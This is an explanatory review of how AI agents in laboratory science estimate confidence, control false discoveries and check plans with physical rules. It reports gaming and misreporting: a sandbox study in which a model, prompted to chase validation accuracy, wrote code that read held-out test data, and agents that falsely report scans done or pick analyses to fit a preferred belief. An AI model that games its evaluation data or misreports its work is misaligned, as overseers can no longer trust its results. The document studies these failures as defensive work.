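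In the experiments, assuming that steps succeed or fail independently made Qwen3.5-9B look less reliable than it was. Multiplying its success rates for the first 20 steps gives 49%, but 62% of runs had no mistake by then. Overconfidence at single steps can distort such estimates more. In a companion test with chains of four questions, multiplying the stated confidences raised calibration error from 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers to 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably linked, the compounded overconfidence contributed about ten times as much to the calibration error as the link did.

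### A separate model trained on recorded runs

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a separate model to estimate the probability that a whole run succeeds. Their method records the token probabilities at every step and condenses them into 48 numbers. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step, how high it is at the first and last steps, and how long the run is. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, turns the 48 numbers into a probability of success. One version discards most of the numbers and keeps only the useful ones.

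The team tested the method on eight sets of questions and tasks, using GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, two sizes of GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each run had succeeded, and its verdicts matched those of human experts 90 to 95% of the time. Each cell in the table gives the calibration error, then the AUROC.

| Source of confidence | SimpleQA (facts) | GPQA (graduate science) | HLE (very hard expert questions) |
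|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101 / 0.699 | 0.424 / 0.614 | 0.686 / 0.604 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| Separate model, reduced version | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

On the first two sets, rescaling the last step's token probabilities alone achieves most of the improvement in calibration. The recorded steps mainly improve the ranking, by about ten points of AUROC on GPQA. On HLE, by contrast, the calibration error falls from 0.656 to 0.031 but the ranking barely improves, so the trained model has mostly learned how rarely the agent succeeds.

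The method worked on SimpleQA with only 100 to 400 labelled runs, but a model trained on one kind of task can fail on another. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on SimpleQA and applied it to another factual set, where its calibration error was 0.070, slightly lower than that of a model trained on that set. On GPQA, its error was 0.304, three times that of a model trained on GPQA. A model trained on multiple-choice reasoning questions had an error of 0.504 on HLE.

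A model trained on seven datasets together was better calibrated on an eighth, GAIA, which tests planning and tool use, than a model trained on GAIA itself (calibration error of 0.118 against 0.142). But its ranking was worse (0.647 against 0.686), and its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. A laboratory that wants better estimates would probably need a few hundred runs of its own kind of experiment, with independently checked outcomes, and an agent whose token probabilities it can read.

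### How well confidence works in science

None of those tasks involved predicting the result of an experiment. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had an agent do this repeatedly. The agent, built on GLM-4.7, wrote algorithms to find short DNA patterns where proteins bind. Before writing each new version, it had to record the range in which it expected the algorithm's test score to fall. Smith tested several variants of the procedure, five of which included this prediction, and ran each variant about ten times.

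With the full procedure, 49% of scores fell inside the predicted range. The figure was 56% when a worksheet enforced the procedure, 59% when the agent's only feedback was an overall score, 61% when it kept no notes on what caused its results, and 32% when it skipped comparing its last prediction with the result. The ranges had no stated probability, so 49% alone does not show poor calibration. The direction of the misses is more informative, because in four of the five variants most of them fell below the range, meaning that the agent expected its code to do better than it did.

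Comparing predictions with results may not help, despite the low figure of 32%. Smith found that the predictions never became more accurate during a run, though they should have if the agent were learning from the comparison. Leaving out the predictions did not lower the final scores either.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, in which models predict the outcomes of other people's experiments. Each of its 405 questions describes an experimental set-up from a physics, chemistry or biology paper published after March 2025. The 15 models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3 and models from the Llama and Qwen families. With web search switched off, they answered 14 to 26% of the questions correctly, compared with about 20% for human experts.

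The large difference between models and experts was in how well they judged their own predictions. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy. The models were right more often on questions the experts had rated feasible, which suggests that some outcomes were easier to predict but the models' own ratings did not identify them. Adding background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points and barely changed their confidence.

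Results are more favourable for newer models and with direct training. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark built from real data on drug effects, gene knockouts and human genetics. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and then gives a probability that a hypothesis is true. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. Half of the hypotheses are true by design.

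Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their probabilities were too low overall, and their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The study design could explain part of this, since a model has no reason to expect exactly half of the hypotheses to be true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration modestly but made the ranking worse.

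Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to give better probabilities. They scored its answers with rules, including the Brier score, that reward an honest probability. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, stating 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% gives a worse score of 0.25. The best trained version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.82, ahead of both frontier models.

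It is less clear how far this carries over to other fields. When Igoe and colleagues trained on two of the three areas and tested on the third, the calibration carried over but the ranking did not. They note that the calibration may have carried over only because all three areas have the same 50:50 balance. A real laboratory's hypotheses are unlikely to split so evenly. The evidence also came as short, structured summaries, which are easier to weigh than papers or raw instrument output.

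The team also tested whether better probabilities help in choosing experiments. A program used the trained model to calculate which experiment should reduce uncertainty the most. Its first choice yielded 0.155 bits of information, about 2.5 times as much as the best choice by a frontier model asked directly to pick one. However, the information was calculated using the trained model, which may favour the program's choices. By another measure, how quickly belief moved towards the right answer, the program did only slightly better than Opus 5. When asked directly to pick an experiment, the trained model did no better than the others, so the gain depended on the explicit calculation.

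These studies found errors in both directions. GLM-4.7 overestimated its own code, and the models in *SciPredict* were often highly confident in wrong answers, but Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol underrated biological hypotheses. No single correction, such as subtracting 20 points from every stated confidence, would work for all these models.

### Filtering claims with conformal prediction

A laboratory can also use confidence scores to decide which statements to keep. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) presents a system for this called Scientific Feasibility Control. It splits an answer into single statements as the model writes it, and gives each a risk score from 0 to 1. The score is the highest of three component scores, which come from a check against written rules such as conservation of energy, a neural model's judgement of the logic, and a check that the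 text agrees with the equations or diagrams. The second and third are weighted. If the risk score is too high, the system discards the statement and generates another from those it has already accepted. It also maps which statements depend on which, and keeps a statement only if it can keep everything the statement relies on.

Conformal prediction sets the cut-off using a calibration set of problems for which someone has already marked the valid statements. For each problem, the system finds how strict the cut-off must be to remove every invalid statement from the answer. It then picks a cut-off strict enough for 90% of such problems.

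At least 90% of filtered answers are guaranteed to contain only statements that are correct and follow from what came before. Like the guarantee for conformal intervals, this one holds only on average and only for problems exchangeable with the calibration problems. The calibration answers must also have gone through the same discarding and rewriting.

Valid statements do not necessarily answer the question. On PhyX, a set of physics problems with diagrams, the system reached a validity of 91.7% but solved only 50.1% of the problems. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of validity does not require relevance, so a true statement that doesn't help solve the problem still passes. An answer would also pass if the filter had removed every statement in it. In practice, the filter kept 80% of the statements at the 90% target, compared with 65% for a filter that treats each statement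 separately.

The evidence for the dependency map is weaker than for the rest of the system. A version without the map did slightly better on PhyX, solving 53.1% of problems and reaching a validity of 92.1%. The system also checks statements against established physics from textbooks and reviewed papers. This suits a textbook derivation, but a calibration set cannot easily include claims like Claim C, because no reference work can be used to check whether a phase that nobody has reported is new.

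### Errors that a model makes every time

Suppose the furnace agent always treats the percentage from the X-ray software as a share of the whole sample, although the percentage excludes glassy material. If a third of the sample is glass, 62% of the crystalline part is about 41% of the whole. If the agent is asked ten times, it answers 62% every time, so the semantic entropy is zero. The token probabilities and stated confidence are also high, even though the answer is wrong.

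Lin and colleagues warn that agents may share training histories, so a second model may agree with the first and be just as wrong, as can happen in an ensemble. The neural judge in a claim filter could make the same mistake, and a written rule would catch it only if someone had considered glass when writing the rule.

Calibration corrects the agent's confidence only on average. If the mistake makes 30% of the agent's reports wrong, checking past reports against weighed mixtures would show that its confidence should be about 70%. But the agent's output looks the same whether or not the sample contains glass, so every report would get the same 70%. Like the constant guess, that confidence is calibrated but can't show which reports are wrong. A model trained on recorded runs has the same problem, because the token probabilities don't distinguish bad runs from good ones.

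An agent that reports "scan completed" whether or not the scan took place is just as hard to detect from its confidence. Some systems therefore rely on a receipt, a signed record from the software that ran the tool, instead of the agent's word. The glass needs a different measurement, in which the laboratory mixes a weighed amount of a known crystal into the powder before the scan. The software will overstate that crystal's share too, and the size of the excess shows how much glass the sample contains.

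## How are false findings limited when an agent runs many tests?

Claim B, about the furnace temperature, had the lowest p-value (0.03) of the 40 recipe changes the agent tried. If the tests were independent and no change had any effect, there would still be a 70% chance of the lowest p-value being 0.03 or less. Under the same assumptions, testing at the usual 5% level would produce two false positives on average, with an 87% chance of at least one.

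The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. Claim B fails because its p-value is 24 times the corrected threshold.

Bonferroni also rejects many real effects. A laboratory that screens recipes can usually tolerate a few false leads if most are real, so it may prefer to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false:

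FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

Here R is the number of reported findings and V is the number of those that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × 0.00125, and reports the findings with the k smallest p-values. Suppose the six smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0030, 0.0046, 0.0060 and Claim B's 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni keeps the first two findings and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first five, so neither keeps Claim B.

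### An error budget for an unknown number of tests

Both methods need the total number of tests, which an agent doesn't know in advance because each result affects what it tries next. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* that repeating Benjamini–Hochberg after every result can reverse earlier decisions, and the agent may already have acted on them.

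An online procedure decides on each result as it arrives, using only that result and earlier ones. The crudest version divides the 5% among an endless series of tests, so the thresholds shrink towards zero and a long search eventually finds almost nothing. LORD, which Javanmard and Montanari introduced in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016), adds to the error budget after each finding. It can do this because a larger number of findings (R) allows more false ones (V) at the same FDR.

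Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses a version in which the threshold for test t is

α_t = W₀γ_t + (α − W₀) Σ γ_(t−τ)

where α is the target FDR, W₀ is the starting budget, and the sum runs over the test numbers τ of all earlier findings. The weights γ add up to 1 over an endless series and set how quickly the budget is spent:

γ_j = 0.0772 × ln(max(j, 2)) / (j × e^√(ln j))

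This gives γ₁ = 0.0535 and γ₂ = 0.0116. With α = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.025, the first threshold is 0.025 × 0.0535, or 0.00134.

| Test | Threshold with no findings | Threshold with one finding, at test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00134 | 0.00134 |
| 2 | 0.00029 | 0.00029 |
| 3 | 0.00025 | 0.00159 |
| 4 | 0.00021 | 0.00050 |
| 5 | 0.00017 | 0.00042 |
| 40 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |

By the 40th test without a finding, the threshold is almost 50 times stricter than Bonferroni's because the total number of tests isn't known in advance. The order of tests also matters, so an agent should usually test its most promising ideas first.

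A later version, LORD++, adds the full 0.05 to the budget for every finding after the first. If the first two tests both produce findings, its threshold for the third test is 0.0032, compared with 0.0019 for the version above. In Robertson and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 tests, LORD++ still found fewer real effects than Benjamini–Hochberg.

### Building the budget into the program

A library that calculates these thresholds can't stop an agent from ignoring them. Sargsyan therefore puts the tests and the budget in a separate controlling program, written in Haskell. Its only function for testing a hypothesis obtains the p-value, calculates the threshold, makes the decision and updates the budget. Haskell's type rules make it impossible to use this function without updating the budget.

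The controlling program also writes a Python harness before the language model writes any code. The harness gives the model's code only exploration data. It then checks the finished result on validation data reserved for that hypothesis, using a fixed statistical test that the model cannot replace. Each hypothesis needs separate validation data because the agent chooses hypotheses after seeing earlier results, and reusing data would let chance patterns that affected one test affect the next. However, testing 40 hypotheses would leave each with only a fortieth of the validation data.

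The model's code might still open the validation file directly, so Sargsyan built a sandbox in which that file does not exist. To test it, Sargsyan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 programs for each combination of prompt and dataset, with the file's exact location always provided. When the prompt rewarded only validation accuracy and encouraged the model to load any test data it could find, every working program read the file when run outside the sandbox, but none could read it inside. With an ordinary prompt, no program contained an attempt to read the file. But the controlling program does not yet use the sandbox, and no sandbox can hide a public dataset that comes with a code library.

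Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, and repeated the simulation 100 times. The p-values of false hypotheses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of true hypotheses clustered near zero.

| Method | False discovery rate | Share of real effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5% threshold | 41% | 64% |
| LORD, with a 5% target | 1.1% | 29% |

In an average run, the fixed threshold yields about 128 real findings and 90 false ones, while LORD yields about 58 real findings and usually no more than one false one. LORD's share of false findings is far below its target partly because it uses its budget slowly. After 10,000 tests without a finding, it would have used only 38% of its starting budget. The simulation tests the LORD rule with valid p-values, but involves no agent or experimental data.

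The case study shows the effect of wrong p-values. Sargsyan tested five changes to a program that classifies wines, first with a t-test that reused overlapping parts of the data and then with a permutation test on separate data. The permutation test compares the observed improvement with the improvements obtained by randomly swapping the old and new programs' scores.

| Change | p-value, t-test | p-value, permutation test | LORD threshold with no findings |
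|---|---|---|---|
| RBF kernel | 1.000 | 0.856 | 0.00134 |
| Feature scaling | 0.00004 | 0.250 | 0.00029 |
| Regularisation | 0.00006 | 1.000 | 0.00025 |
| Polynomial kernel | 0.016 | 0.773 | 0.00021 |
| Feature selection | 0.00009 | 0.125 | 0.00017 |

Three changes passed LORD with the t-test because the test treated 30 overlapping splits as independent. In a separate check with no real differences, the t-test gave false positives 37% of the time, versus 4.9% for the permutation test. The permutation test found no improvements on the wine data, although Sargsyan notes that feature scaling does help there. On a larger artificial dataset, with about 720 validation examples per hypothesis, it found all three real improvements and rejected both dummy ones.

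### Trying to refute a claim

A valid p-value accounts only for chance. If every run at 900 °C used a newer batch of powder, the new batch could have raised the yield, and Claim B could pass any threshold even if temperature had no effect.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* proposes a falsification-first standard for claims that agents draw from existing data. The agent must look for confounding, selection, measurement error or arbitrary choices that would overturn its conclusion, and must report its best attempt at refutation with the result. Scientists have always known that such checks matter, but the checks took time away from publishing. The paper's main argument is that if an agent can produce an analysis with very little effort, it can attempt a refutation just as easily. Journals could require code that runs, and reviewers could use agents to try to refute the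 main claim.

The paper demonstrates the danger with two agents given the same US health survey. The agent asked for evidence that higher vitamin D is associated with less depression reported p = 0.0006, while the agent asked for evidence of no association reported p = 0.855. The difference came partly from the prompts, which told the second agent to ignore the survey's sampling design and adjust for little beyond age and sex. The example shows that plausible choices can reverse a conclusion, but not that agents would make those choices without being told to.

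*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that derives testable consequences from a hypothesis, discards irrelevant ones and tests the rest on existing databases. It then converts each test's p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. The formula is e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5.

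POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests and can stop at any time. At the 5% level, it accepts a hypothesis once the product reaches 1/0.05, or 20. Two new furnace experiments with p = 0.01 each would give a product of 25, enough to accept Claim B. The original p = 0.03 must not count, because the agent chose the claim based on that result. Guo (2026) simulated this mistake in *Evidence-Gated Research*. Testing a candidate on the same data used to select it raised the false acceptance rate from 0.052% to 3.8%, and using fresh data lowered it to 0.063%.

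With a 10% limit on false acceptances, POPPER accepted 8 to 10% of false hypotheses and 58 to 64% of true ones on three benchmarks. Without the relevance check, false acceptances rose to 30% or more on two of the three. POPPER performed about as well as nine computational biologists and worked 9.7 times faster, so testing a claim's consequences can be quick when the data already exist. Huang and colleagues analysed the system's failures and found that 36% came from misread p-values and 28% from ineffective test designs.

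Agents that test hypotheses by trying to refute them still need error control. POPPER's limit applies to each hypothesis separately, so 40 false hypotheses would still produce up to four false acceptances on average. Repeated testing can also reject true claims. If a true claim has to pass 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

Refuting a claim takes more work when it needs new experiments, as it would for the powder batch in Claim B. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) tried this in a physical laboratory in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*. Their agent grew 18 thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, alternating between temperatures it predicted would work and ones it predicted would fail. After a poor film at 600 °C, it concluded that the best temperature was lower and predicted failure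 at 700 °C, but the 700 °C film was well ordered. It later predicted a crystallinity score of 0.2 at 650 °C but measured 54.9, which led it to the best result, 61.6 at 670 °C.

Nine experiments, half of the total, tested conditions the agent expected to fail, and two of them changed the direction of the search. The agent judged its own predictions without statistical error control, and this was only one campaign, so the results don't show how often such experiments are worth running.

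### What the error budget misses

LORD counts only the tests submitted to it. If someone runs the whole search five times and reports only the best run, the reported result exceeds the error budget even if each run stayed within it. Detecting this requires a record of the abandoned runs. Sargsyan also notes that the model could choose a weak baseline, which would make any change look like an improvement.

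Choices within an analysis are harder to count. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code agents the same data and question but opposing beliefs. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. When asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposite effects. They did so even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, though the gap between the reported effects was smaller.

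Across four questions, 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors. In a sample of 40 reports, a majority of human reviewers passed 78%. Under an error budget, each report would have counted as one test, not 100. A run cost about $1.68, so someone could cheaply repeat it until they got the answer they preferred.

Miao and colleagues propose an m-value, which measures how unusual a result is among reasonable analyses of the same data. Agents with different beliefs generate many analyses, and the m-value is twice the share of acceptable analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. For the immigration question, they collected 4,392 such analyses for about $100. Of the results that human teams had reported, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%. But the m-value depends on which analyses the agents produce, so a mistake common to most of those analyses would make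 a wrong result look typical.

An accurate count of tests is not enough to limit false findings if the tests depend on one another. Suppose the agent compares all 40 recipe changes with the same baseline sample. If the baseline reading is too low, all 40 changes look better than they are. The original proof that LORD controls the FDR assumes independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantee to some positively related tests, and *e-GAI* (2025) uses e-values to handle more complex dependence.

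Neither extension helps if the agent counts related measurements as independent within a single test. In a simulation by Guo with closely related measurements, this mistake raised false acceptances from 1.3% to 73%. In the furnace laboratory, ten scans of powder from one firing count as one repeat of the experiment.

A bias shared by every test can also make a false finding pass any threshold, given enough readings. Suppose a higher temperature doesn't raise the yield, but hotter runs produce more glass, which the X-ray percentage leaves out, so the yield at 900 °C looks 4 points higher than it is. If single readings scatter by 3.2 points, four readings at each temperature give a p-value of about 0.08. Forty readings at each give about 0.00000002, which is low enough to pass every LORD threshold in the table.

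## How do written rules check an agent's plans and conclusions?

A written rule can catch a bias that extra readings would miss, because it checks a plan or claim against knowledge from outside the data. For example, a laboratory could forbid its agent to report an X-ray percentage as a share of the whole sample unless a weighed standard had shown how much glass the powder contained.

### Rules that block and rules that lower a score

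A hard constraint blocks any option that breaks it, while a soft constraint, or preference, only lowers that option's score. A big enough advantage elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

Suppose the furnace agent ranks recipes by predicted yield and subtracts 10 points from any that exceed the furnace's rating of 1,100 °C. A recipe at 1,250 °C with a predicted yield of 85% scores 75 and a recipe at 900 °C with a predicted yield of 70% scores 70, so the agent would choose the recipe that damages the furnace. If the rating is a hard constraint, the agent rejects the hotter recipe whatever its yield.

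*OperAItor* (2026), a system for keeping chemical plants running through faults, uses a safety margin that is 1 at the normal operating point, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. If a furnace normally runs at 900 °C, its limit is 1,100 °C and the scale is linear, a step at 1,000 °C has a margin of 0.5 and a step at 1,250 °C has a margin of −0.75. A laboratory could use the same margin to block steps that score below 0 and to choose among the rest, preferring larger margins.

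### How BioProAgent checks a protocol

*BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a biologist's request into instructions for laboratory robots. A state machine, a program that moves between a fixed list of states according to fixed rules, determines what the language model may do next.

1. The language model writes a draft protocol in ordinary prose.
2. A language-model reviewer looks for missing controls, safety problems and faulty logic, and passes or fails the draft. A failed draft goes back for revision.
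3. The language model converts the approved draft into machine code.
4. A rule engine, which is ordinary code, compares every operation with a registry of limits for 22 instruments.
5. If an operation breaks a limit, the state machine sends the code back for repair. The code cannot run until it passes.

Under the registry's rules, the centrifuge accepts forces from 500 to 15,000 times gravity (g), and the incubator may not shake an unsealed plate. A container must hold more liquid than the amount the robot will draw plus the amount the tip can't reach.

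The rule engine combines its checks by multiplying them:

pass(P) = ∏ ∏ check(op, c)

The first product runs over every operation op in protocol P, and the second over every rule c for the instrument that performs that operation. Each check equals 1 if the operation obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so a single violation makes the product zero. Suppose a furnace protocol has four operations with three rules each, and one operation breaks a rule by calling for 1,250 °C. Eleven of the 12 checks equal 1, so their average would be 92%, but their product is zero and the protocol fails. A protocol at 900 °C with twice the right amount of one ingredient would pass all 12 checks, because they don't test whether the amounts are right.

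The reviewer in step 2 also gives a yes-or-no answer, but this is a model's judgement, which can be wrong in either direction. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) tested a similar reviewer on equations for how materials deform under load. When the reviewer was an Opus model without numerical tools, 97% of the equations it flagged as breaking physical constraints in fact obeyed them.

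A repair can also satisfy the rule but spoil the experiment. In one example from BioProAgent, the draft code spins a sample at 25,000 g for 15 minutes, and the repaired code lowers the force to 15,000 g without changing the time. In a given rotor, the distance particles settle is roughly proportional to force multiplied by time, so they settle only about 60% as far as intended. At the lower force, the spin would need to last 25 minutes to match the original. The original error would have stopped the run, but the repaired protocol runs and may leave some of the material in the liquid.

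### What the compliance scores measure

The paper's main result is 95.6% physical compliance, compared with 21.0% for ReAct, a common agent design that alternates between reasoning and calling tools. These figures are average scores, not the share of protocols that passed. Each protocol starts at 1 and loses 0.2 for every critical violation and 0.05 for every warning, with a minimum of zero. An average of 95.6% could therefore mean about one critical violation in every five protocols, or nearly one warning in each.

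The comparison with ReAct also needs care, because ReAct had access to the same rule engine but often didn't call it. Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that most of ReAct's failed runs stopped without producing any code, so its 21.0% may partly reflect missing plans rather than dangerous ones.

Simply asking a language model for the code, with no agent at all, gave the highest compliance.

| System | Physical compliance | Parameter accuracy |
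|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 99.5% | 0.295 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted directly | 99.6% | 0.287 |
| ReAct | 21.0% | 0.103 |
| AutoGPT | 91.1% | 0.468 |
| BioProAgent | 95.6% | 0.610 |

Parameter accuracy is a language model's rating of how completely and correctly the code reproduces the steps and settings of a reference protocol. GPT-4o broke almost no rules because it wrote simple, cautious code, and code that leaves out the difficult steps has few chances to break a limit. High compliance therefore does not show that a protocol is correct. BioProAgent's higher parameter accuracy is stronger evidence in its favour than its compliance, although a score of 0.610 still leaves a lot wrong or missing.

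Most of the improvement in compliance came from forcing the model to work in a fixed order rather than from the rules themselves. Removing the state machine, which enforces that order, lowered compliance from 95.6% to 4.9%, while removing the draft review and the rule engine lowered it only to 90.2%.

In a test with 30 planted errors, BioProAgent corrected 90% and the three general-purpose agents corrected none. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a reasoning model prompted directly, corrected 93.3%. BioProAgent did better than DeepSeek on nine long protocols, with a parameter accuracy of 0.718 compared with 0.414.

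All of these tests took place in simulation. The paper's claim that unsafe actions are almost impossible also rests on the assumptions that the registry contains every relevant physical limit and that the system matches every name in the request to the right device.

### Limits around a real instrument

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested hard limits on an instrument at the University of Toronto. The instrument combines liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture, with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by mass. The goal was to find which of six oxidant systems, at which of four doses, produced the largest amount of an organic dye.

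The agent proposed the experiment. Chemists reviewed it and prepared a plate of 28 wells by hand. A researcher then approved the campaign's objective, measurement method, injection volume, permitted wells and maximum number of injections. Within those limits, the agent chose what to measure next without asking. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

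The agent could not command the instrument directly. Software on the laboratory server and on the instrument's computer checked each request and refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
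| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

None of these refusals concerned chemistry. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues describe their checks as operational, meaning the checks control which requests reach the instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous, let alone whether its conclusion is right.

The scientific result needed other evidence. Potassium permanganate at the highest dose gave the strongest dye signal. The best wells of the next three oxidants gave 7 to 8% of that signal, too close together to rank with a measurement uncertainty of about 13%. A separate analysis in the manufacturer's software also put permanganate far ahead. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and a pure sample that the team synthesised produced the same signals. However, each condition had only one well, so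 the experiment does not show how much the result would vary across repeated reactions.

The team also replayed the stored measurements to test how effectively the agent, running on Claude Opus 5, chose wells when it could not measure them all. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It found the best well in every simulated campaign that allowed eight or more injections. However, random order is a weak baseline, and the replay did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimisation or a simple fixed schedule.

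The campaign's limits could also be bypassed. About 20 minutes after approving a maximum of 20 injections, the researcher wanted every well measured. The interface didn't allow changes to an approved campaign, so the new limit of 30 was written directly into the campaign record, skipping the approval step. The change was legitimate, but it shows that a hard constraint also depends on who can edit the record that stores it. Nobody tested the emergency stop during the campaign.

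Another design leaves out dangerous commands. In *PACE-SIMS* (2026), an agent operating a commercial mass spectrometer can call only a short list of bounded operations. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) adds that software must reject bad settings before they reach the instrument, however the prompt is worded.

*MADS-CPS* applies rules to a whole run instead of single requests. Its contract sets the conditions for a run to count as trustworthy and lists the records it must contain. A program checks those records and tests whether a replay gives the same result. The gate before any irreversible step "fails closed", meaning that missing evidence stops the run. In the furnace laboratory, a missing calibration record could block a firing even if every planned temperature were below 1,100 °C.

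The checker gave the right verdict on every planted fault in eight test cases, and in a separate experiment the replays matched in all the reported settings. This is good evidence that the checker applies its contract correctly, but eight constructed cases are much weaker evidence that the contract covers the faults that occur in a working laboratory.

A gate that requires evidence also needs a rule about who may supply it, because otherwise an agent could open the gate by asserting that conditions were safe. *OperAItor* treats a language model's diagnosis as an untrusted hypothesis, which cannot by itself count as the required evidence.

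### Testing conclusions against physical laws

Rules can also test a claim after the experiment. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark of problems in condensed matter physics, recommends that scientific language models have built-in checks of units, conservation laws and limiting cases.

A units check carries the unit through every calculation. If a furnace heats up by 5 °C per minute for 3 hours, multiplying 5 by 3 gives 15 degree-hours per minute, which is not a temperature. Converting the hours to minutes gives the correct rise of 900 °C. Missing units are just as risky. A bare "1,250" in an old recipe might mean 1,250 °C, which would damage the furnace, or 1,250 °F (677 °C), which is harmless. *LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents and instruments, therefore makes units mandatory for every physical quantity. A units check doesn't help with Claim A, however, because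 shares of weight and of X-ray intensity are both percentages.

Conservation of mass limits how much product a recipe can make. Suppose the furnace heats barium carbonate and titanium dioxide to make barium titanate:

BaCO₃ + TiO₂ → BaTiO₃ + CO₂

Ten grams of the correct mixture can give at most 8.4 grams of barium titanate, because 1.6 grams leave as carbon dioxide. If the agent reports 9.2 grams of pure product, it must be wrong, and that weight suggests the reaction is only about half finished. But a weight of 8.4 grams doesn't prove success, since a different barium titanate (Ba₂TiO₄) and leftover titanium dioxide would together weigh the same.

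A program can check a chemical formula by testing whether its charges balance. In compounds like BaTiO₃, barium usually has a charge of +2, titanium +4 and oxygen −2, so the formula's charges add up to zero (2 + 4 − 6). If the agent proposed BaTiO₄, the total would be −2, and the program could flag the formula before anyone searched for the compound. The software in *El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026) runs a related test before quantum-chemical calculations, checking that a molecule's charge is consistent with its spin state. A molecule with an even number of electrons, for instance, cannot have exactly one unpaired electron.

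Thermodynamics limits how much heat a generator can turn into work. For a generator working between 900 °C and 25 °C (1,173 and 298 kelvin), the limit is 1 − 298/1,173, or 75%. If the agent reports that a generator made from its new solid achieves 80%, the measurement or the calculation is wrong. A report of 60% passes this check, although such a generator would be far more efficient than any known generator of its type.

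Laws that link several measured quantities can also help expose invented data. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) applies Ohm's law to electrical data by subtracting voltage divided by current from the stated resistance at every time step. In real data, the differences should scatter around zero by about as much as expected from the instruments' errors. The three standard formulas for power must also agree. At 10 volts, 2 amperes and 5 ohms, they all give 20 watts, so a table that lists 23 watts is inconsistent. Differences of exactly zero would also be suspicious if the resistance came from a separate instrument, because real readings have noise. An agent that knows about the check could still invent numbers that pass it.

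All these checks are better at refuting claims than at confirming them. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* says this about its numerical tests, which try an equation at many sampled deformations. A single violation proves that the equation breaks the constraint, but a pass means only that the test found no counterexample.

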